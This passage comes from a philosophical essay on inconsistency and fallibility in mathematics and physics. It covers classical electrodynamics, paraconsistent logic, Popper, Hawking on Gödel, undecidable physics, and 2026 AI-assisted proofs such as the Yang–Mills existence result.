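3. Energy is conserved, so the electron must lose the energy that it radiates. This contradicts the first step.

The force law includes only external fields, not the electron's own. Physicists use it to calculate the orbit, then put that orbit into Maxwell's equations to calculate the radiation. The results are very accurate, and Frisch concluded that a successful theory need not be consistent.

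Gordon Belot replied that the exact force law includes the electron's own field and that the usual version is an approximation. With the exact law, the contradiction disappears. Muller agrees, and argues that a charge cannot be affected by one part of the field around it but not the rest. When physicists write that the force from the electron's own field is zero, he says, they mean that it is small enough to neglect.

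But the exact law is hard to use. The field of a point charge is infinite at the charge itself, so to calculate the additional force we need a model of the electron's size and shape, which the theory doesn't provide. Vickers (2008), in *Frisch, Muller and Belot on an Inconsistency in Classical Electrodynamics*, suggests a simpler solution. To derive the contradiction, Frisch needs the claim that an electron's own field exerts no force on it, but the calculations need only the formula for the force from outside fields and can leave open whether there is any other force. Removing the claim gives a version that supports all of Frisch's models and from which his contradiction no longer follows.

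This seems to be the best answer, because leaving a quantity out of a calculation is different from asserting that it is zero. That assertion is also false in practice. Electrons in early synchrotrons lost about 1,000 electronvolts of energy per turn, and in more modern ones they lose about 300 million, so physicists have to take the loss into account.

In a later paper, *Conceptual Problems in Classical Electrodynamics*, Frisch concedes that the inconsistency is less significant than he had suggested, but maintains that no exact and fully satisfactory classical theory underlies the approximations. Whether such a theory exists depends largely on what particles it has to allow. Steane (2014), in *Reduced-order Abraham-Lorentz-Dirac equation and the consistency of classical electromagnetism*, argues that the theory is consistent if we accept that a point particle with finite charge and finite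 inertia is impossible. *Proof the non-existence of causal classical electrodynamics of point charged particles* (2022) also concludes that there is no proper theory of point charges. Both papers therefore trace the problem to point charges, and a consistent theory seems to be available if we can do without them.

### How people kept contradictory premises apart

In all these cases, people used each premise only for certain steps. The philosophers Bryson Brown and Graham Priest described this strategy in 2004 as "chunk and permeate". We divide the premises into groups that are each consistent, reason normally within each group, and let only certain kinds of results pass from one group to another. In the calculus example, the first group includes "o is not zero" and produces 2x + o. Only this result passes to the second group, which includes "o is zero" and produces 2x. The proof that 1 =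 2 fails because o × 1 = o × 2 can be derived only in the second group, while division by o is allowed only in the first.

This strategy only works if people know which premises conflict. Berkeley could point to the two assumptions about o, and physicists could see that Bohr's orbits violated the classical theory. The physicists could also compare their results with experiments, and Vickers observes that they treated those results as less certain than the premises. Turing worried about contradictions that nobody has found. We don't know which premises to separate until we know where the contradiction is. We also can't check a theorem about infinite sets against a measurement.

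### Logics that tolerate contradictions

Wittgenstein predicted that mathematicians would one day study calculi containing contradictions and be proud of having "emancipated themselves from consistency" (Hewitt 2013, *"Hidden" contradictions*). Such calculi now exist in paraconsistent logic, where a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence.

One of the simplest is Priest's "logic of paradox" of 1979, in which a sentence can be true, false or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are, where "at least true" covers both "true" and "both". Let A be both true and false, and let B be only false:

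- A is at least true, and so is not-A.
- "A or B" is at least true, because A is.
- B is not true at all.

The step from "A or B" and not-A to B is therefore invalid, so the usual derivation of every statement from a contradiction fails. But modus ponens also fails if "if A then B" means "not-A or B", as in ordinary mathematics, and many standard proofs are then invalid.

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had proposed a different approach in 1948, based on a discussion among several people. A sentence is accepted if at least one participant's position includes it. One person may hold A and another not-A, but nobody holds "A and not-A", so this sentence isn't accepted and nothing follows from it. The drawback is that we can't automatically combine two accepted sentences into one. Bohr's contemporaries did something similar when they accepted two theories without drawing every conclusion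 that the two implied together.

Tolerating contradictions is not enough to save Frege's or Church's system, because Curry's derivation of 0=1 uses "if … then" but not negation. A logic for such systems must also restrict the ordinary rules for "if … then", which supports Turing's first objection.

Priest's work on inconsistent arithmetic, which Matthíasson cites, gives examples of such theories. A theory can treat all numbers from 1,000 upwards as a single object and use the logic of paradox. The sentence "1,000 = 1,001" is then true, because both sides stand for the same object, and also false, because that object represents different numbers. "0=1" is only false, so the theory doesn't prove everything. Every true sentence of ordinary arithmetic is still true, though it may also be false, and because there are only finitely many objects, a program can determine which sentences are true.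 This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorems, which apply only to consistent theories.

This theory never gives a wrong answer for a sum whose result is below 1,000, so an engineer could use it to design small bridges. But it proves every universal sentence that holds for the numbers up to 1,000. For example, it proves Goldbach's conjecture, because every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes, and 1,000 represents all larger numbers in this theory. It would prove the conjecture even if some larger even number were a counterexample.

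## Does the theorem explain why scientific theories are fallible and established facts are not?

Physicists have got good predictions from contradictory premises, as the previous section showed, so a theory can succeed without being consistent. Many people nevertheless cite the second incompleteness theorem to explain why any scientific theory might turn out to be false, while established facts stay as they are. Their argument goes roughly like this:

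1. Scientific theories use mathematics, so they contain arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory that contains arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.
3. So nobody can verify that a scientific theory is consistent.
4. A theory that nobody can verify to be consistent is always open to doubt.
5. Facts are not theories and need no consistency proof, so this doubt does not affect them.

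Gödel's theorem does not explain why scientific theories are fallible or why established facts are much less likely to be wrong. An established fact here is a particular claim that people have settled by a finite check or observation that others can repeat.

### A consistent theory can be false

Few scientific theories are formal theories whose proofs a program could check. Some contain no arithmetic, such as "All mammals give birth to live young," which zoologists gave up in 1884 when William Caldwell confirmed that the platypus lays eggs. Even when a physical theory does contain arithmetic, step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because another theory may prove the physical theory consistent, as ZFC does for Peano arithmetic (PA).

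Step 4 is the most misleading because it suggests that a consistency proof would remove the doubt. Euclidean geometry is a counterexample. Tarski's version contains too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, and people can verify that it is consistent. But it is false as a theory of physical space. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the Sun's mass curves the space around it, so a circle around the Sun is slightly shorter than 2π times its measured radius. Astronomers have confirmed the curvature by timing radio signals that pass close to the Sun.

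Newton's theory of gravity failed in a similar way. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). This showed that the theory was wrong without revealing a contradiction in it, and a consistency proof would not have changed that. Consistency rules out false sums because calculation from the axioms would contradict them, but no such calculation contradicts a false claim about a planet, so only observation can reveal the mistake.

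### Where the fallibility comes from

David Hume pointed out in 1739, almost two centuries before Gödel's theorem, that past cases do not logically guarantee future ones. A scientific law covers unlimited cases, and people have examined only some of them. The rest may differ in ways nobody has thought of. Until 1956 physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible, and many experiments supported this. Then Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested it for the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Within months Chien-Shiung Wu found that cobalt nuclei emit electrons mostly opposite to their spin. In the mirror image, the electrons would go mostly along the spin, which does not happen.

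Different theories can also fit the same data. Suppose someone measures a quantity y at x = 0, 1 and 2 and gets 0, 1 and 2. The law y = x fits perfectly, but so does y = x + x(x−1)(x−2), because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the first law gives 3 and the second gives 9. A measurement there would decide between them, but we could then write other laws that fit all four points. Scientists prefer the simpler law, usually with good reason, but the data alone don't rule out the others.

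Finally, people make mistakes about what a theory predicts, because predictions depend on further assumptions. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had placed it. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, by a planet that he called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

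All three problems would remain if every theory could prove its own consistency.

### Popper on refutation and consistency

The philosopher Karl Popper made fallibility the centre of his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He argued that no number of observations can verify a law, but that one accepted counterexample refutes it. He therefore called a theory scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. He thought a law is best understood as a prohibition, as when the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines.

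Popper required every theory, scientific or not, to be consistent. Every statement follows from a contradictory theory, so the theory doesn't separate the statements it rules out from those it allows, and nobody can learn anything from it. He separately required a scientific theory to rule out some possible observations. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" is consistent, but no weather could refute it.

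Popper treats consistency as a condition for testing a theory properly, not as evidence that the theory is true. His argument for fallibility starts from Hume's problem and does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

Le Verrier's two planets seem to be a problem for Popper, because scientists can protect a law from any counterexample by adding assumptions. Popper answered that an added assumption is acceptable if it makes the theory easier to test. Le Verrier's assumptions that Neptune and Vulcan existed both met this standard. The first told astronomers where to point their telescopes, and the second was testable enough that they could eventually reject it. Popper's standard is a rule about how scientists should behave, so it can make refutations useful but not certain.

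### How a consistency claim resembles a law

Con(ZFC) also rules something out, because it means that 0=1 cannot be derived in ZFC. A single such derivation would refute it, but checking derivations one by one can never prove it.

| | "There are no perpetual motion machines" | "There is no derivation of 0=1 in ZFC" |
|---|---|---|
| What would refute it | One working machine | One derivation |
| What a search without success shows | None of the machines people have examined works | None of the derivations people have examined ends in 0=1 |
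| How sure a refutation would be | People would have to rule out a hidden source of energy | Anyone could check the derivation line by line |
| How people could prove it | From other laws, which also depend on observation | From mathematical principles that ZFC does not contain |

This resemblance explains why people treat the long use of ZFC much as they treat the long record of a physical law. But it comes from the form of the two claims, which Goldbach's conjecture shares even though it isn't about consistency. So the resemblance does not support the argument that Gödel's theorem makes science fallible.

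It also has exceptions. People can prove a universal claim about numbers or programs without checking every case, as they did when they proved that Skelet #1, a five-state machine, never halts. They can also prove some consistency claims this way, such as that the toy theory with two sentences is consistent. Physicists can derive laws too, as Newton derived Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion from his own, but such a derivation always depends on some law that rests on observation.

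The difference is smaller for ZFC, because nobody has proved its consistency from principles that a doubter would accept. The evidence for its consistency is mostly that nobody has found a contradiction, which is the same kind of evidence that people have for a scientific law.

Some laws don't have this form. Popper noticed that a single case can't refute "every metal has a melting point", because a metal that stays solid at 3,000 degrees might still melt at 4,000. This law combines "every" with "some", as does "each time the program raises the bridge, it later lowers it".

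### Why a finite check is safer than a theory

Four prime numbers give a striking pattern:

- 2² − 1 = 3
- 2³ − 1 = 7
- 2⁵ − 1 = 31
- 2⁷ − 1 = 127

When p is 2, 3, 5 or 7, 2ᵖ − 1 is 3, 7, 31 or 127, all of which are prime. Someone might propose the law that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever p is. The law is false, because the next prime is 11, and 2¹¹ − 1 is 2,047, which is 23 × 89.

The claim that refutes it, 23 × 89 = 2,047, is extremely secure. We can check it by hand, since 23 × 90 is 2,070, and subtracting 23 leaves 2,047. We could also lay out 23 rows of 89 blocks and count them. Neither check uses infinite sets or induction. If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, it would also prove that 23 × 89 is not 2,047, but counting the blocks would still give 2,047.

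A law, like a set of axioms, can't be more probable than any one of its consequences. The claim about 2,047 has very little content by comparison, so little in it could be wrong. Other people can also repeat the whole check. If one person in a hundred gets this multiplication wrong, three people working separately will all get it wrong one time in a million.

We can also rely on a finite check without first proving that arithmetic is consistent, since demanding such a proof would start the regress described earlier. Step 5 of the argument is therefore right that facts need no consistency proof, but wrong to conclude that they are free of doubt.

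### How established facts can be wrong

The figure of one in a million assumes that the three people make independent mistakes. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Anyone who repeated the division on another Pentium with the same fault got the same wrong answer. People could find the error by using a different type of processor or doing the division by hand.

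Observations can be wrong in the same way. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, had covered the 730 kilometres from CERN in Geneva to a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would. In November they repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same result. A few months later they found the main cause, a badly connected fibre-optic cable that delayed a timing signal. Physicists on another experiment in the same laboratory found that the neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

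In both cases the observers read their instruments correctly. People can also misread what they see, even when many others see the same thing. In the sixteenth century the astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the brightest stars as about a fifteenth of the Moon's width. He argued against Copernicus that if the Earth moved, the stars would have to be so far away that, to appear that wide, they would have to be absurdly large. But the width comes mostly from the way light spreads in the eye, and the stars' true apparent widths are thousands of times smaller. Tycho's measurement was repeatable, but to infer the size of the stars from it, he had to assume that the eye shows their true shape, and that assumption was false.

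Popper thought that every report depends on theory to some extent. Even "here is a glass of water" implies that the liquid would freeze or boil under certain conditions, and nobody checks them all. He compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being.

This is correct, but it doesn't make reports and laws equally fallible. A report that this glass contains water could be wrong about one glass, and a few more tests would settle it for all practical purposes, while a law about all water could be wrong about every sample. The difference between theories and established facts is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much a claim covers and how independently people can check it.

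### Hawking's lecture on the end of physics

According to the subtitle of Wolchover's column, Gödel proved that there can never be a mathematical "theory of everything". In physics, this phrase means a single set of laws for all particles and forces, and some physicists think Gödel's theorems rule that out too.

In his lecture *Godel and the End of Physics*, Stephen Hawking (2002) doubted that anyone can state the laws of the universe in a finite number of principles, although he had earlier expected physicists to find such a theory soon. He gave three reasons, some stronger than others.

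Hawking's most direct reason is that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results can't be proved, some physical questions can't be answered. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, stated with wooden blocks. Can we always divide an even number of blocks into two piles, neither of which can be arranged in a rectangle (apart from a single row)? He set this example aside because a finite number of trials settles the question for any given number of blocks. Only the question about all numbers might be unanswerable.

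He put more weight on self-reference. We and our models are part of the universe that the models describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, like Gödel's sentence, and "one might therefore expect it to be either inconsistent or incomplete". A simple imaginary universe shows that this doesn't follow. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of an endless grid is alive or dead, and two rules determine the next step:

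- A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies.
- A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

People have built patterns in this grid that work as general-purpose computers. A pattern could therefore store the two rules and calculate with them, which is the kind of self-reference that Hawking described. Deciding whether a given pattern ever dies out is as hard as the halting problem, so any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true claims of the form "this pattern never dies out" unproved. Yet the two rules are a complete theory of everything for this universe, because they determine every later step.

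Gödel's theorems limit what people can derive from laws about an unlimited future. They don't limit how briefly people can state the laws.

Hawking's third reason comes from physics. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place forms a black hole, so a region can hold only a limited amount of information. Therefore, no model inside the universe could predict everything in unlimited detail. This is a serious argument, but it does not use Gödel's theorem, and Hawking called the connection an analogy.

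### Undecidability and a theory of everything

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) go further in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, arguing that a purely computational theory of everything is impossible. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms from which calculation should produce space and time themselves. Gödel's, Tarski's and Chaitin's theorems show that such a system leaves some truths out. Faizal and colleagues conclude that people can reach the missing truths only by "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

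This conclusion fails because executing rules is different from proving what they will produce, a distinction named in the title of a reply, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025). A computer runs the Game of Life by applying two rules repeatedly, without having to prove where the pattern will end up. A simulated universe could likewise contain patterns whose long-term fate no formal theory settles. The appeal to non-algorithmic understanding also needs the premise that people can recognise truths no program can, which Lucas and Penrose failed to establish.

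Physics contains undecidable problems. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf showed how to describe a grid of interacting particles whose spectral gap, the difference between its lowest energy and the next one up, depends on whether a chosen program halts. No general method can therefore calculate the gap from the description. The result concerns an infinitely large grid. For any finite sample, a finite calculation gives the energies as precisely as anyone wants, although it may be far too long to carry out. Even in the infinite case, nothing is wrong with the laws. People know exactly what the laws are but have no general way to work out this consequence.

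*Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* (2023) concludes that unless space and time are discrete, we can never decide whether a given theory is the final one. We can never be sure that a theory is final, but the ordinary limits of evidence are enough to show this, because the next experiment might contradict a theory however well it has done so far. Discreteness alone wouldn't remove undecidability either, since the Game of Life is discrete and some questions about it are undecidable.

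### Singularities as incomplete models

The word "incomplete" has a different meaning in the theory of black holes. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that general relativity implies a singularity if gravity has formed a trapped surface (a closed surface from which even outgoing light converges), matter never has a repulsive effect on light, and space extends without limit.

The central step is short. Let θ be the rate at which a front of light spreads, so that θ is negative if the front is shrinking, and let λ measure how far the light has travelled. The assumption about matter gives

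dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2.

A front that starts to shrink therefore shrinks faster and faster, and θ reaches minus infinity before λ reaches 2/|θ₀|, where θ₀ is the initial rate. With θ₀ = −0.5 per kilometre, the rays cross within 4 kilometres. Because space is also unlimited in extent, the path of at least one light ray must end after a finite distance and can't continue. Physicists call such a spacetime "geodesically incomplete".

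The astrophysicist Gustavo Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, argues that singularities are places where a model stops representing anything, rather than objects, and are a sign that physicists should look for a better theory. This reading is convincing, and he notes that most philosophers of science who work on the subject now hold it.

His comparison with Gödel's theorem is less successful. He first writes that Penrose's result involves no self-reference, but later calls self-reference the deepest analogy between the two theorems. The first statement is correct, because Penrose's proof deals only with the geometry of light rays and never encodes claims about what general relativity can prove. Gödel's theorem also yields a sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes, whereas general relativity does imply that the path ends.

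Romero also points out that Gödel's theorem does not stop people from stating individual physical theories as axioms, since they can add axioms when they cannot prove a result they need. This is correct about writing down the laws, but each enlarged theory with enough arithmetic will leave other sentences undecided.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, give a similar example without black holes. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in these equations, and Lean confirmed the proof. Real fluids consist of molecules and don't reach the infinite speeds of a singularity, so by proving a theorem about the equations, people learned that the equations stop being accurate before that point.

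### A consistency result for a physical theory

In 2026 physicists also obtained something close to a proof that an important physical theory makes sense, which the argument at the start of this section treats as impossible.

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a 2026 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that physicists use these theories through well-tested approximations and simulations, but that nobody had stated the exact quantum theory as axioms and proved that the axioms make sense. One difficulty is that quantum fields fluctuate at every scale, however small, so simple calculations give infinite results. Physicists can avoid the infinities by replacing space and time with a grid of points, but someone then has to show that the results approach a sensible limit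 as the grid gets finer.

To prove that such a theory exists, mathematicians construct an object and show that it satisfies the axioms, which require, for example, that the theory's predictions do not depend on place or direction. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, did this in Lean for the simplest case, the free field, whose particles don't affect one another. Such an object is a model of the axioms, as the natural numbers are a model of PA, so constructing it also proves the axioms consistent.

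In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of this kind for pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force without any quarks. OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to review it, and he assembled a committee of five. Lean had checked the proof, but the committee still had to compare the proof's definitions with the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

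Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is therefore consistent if Lean's logic is. The proof is a great achievement, but it has barely changed physicists' confidence in the theory. The Chinese article *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (Huxiu, 2026) describes the 1,147-page proof as support for what physicists had already assumed. They trusted the theory because its predictions agreed with experiments, and they would still trust it if someone found a mistake in the proof.

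The result leaves the other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, unsolved, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The mass gap is the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, which would help explain why the strong force has a short range. The theory also leaves out quarks, which protons contain. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, OpenAI's wider result also concerns quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked each item as unassessed.

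No proof of this kind can show that the theory describes nature. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, requires a proof for a family of theories, one for each symmetry group of a certain kind. At most one of them can be the right theory of the strong force. Physicists use the one with three "colours", the charges on which this force acts, and they learned that number from experiments.

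In one such experiment, physicists collide electrons with their antiparticles and compare how often the collisions produce quarks and muons (heavier relatives of the electron). At moderate energies, the predicted ratio of quarks to muons is the number of colours times the sum of the squared charges of the three lightest quarks. That sum is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, so the predicted ratio is 2 with three colours and 4/3 with two. The measured ratio is slightly above 2, and small corrections account for the excess.

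Nobody can run a comparable test for quantum gravity, because it would need machines far beyond present technology. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) notes that AI can already produce theories in this field that are self-consistent but untestable. Proving one of them consistent would give physicists no reason to prefer it to the other consistent ones.
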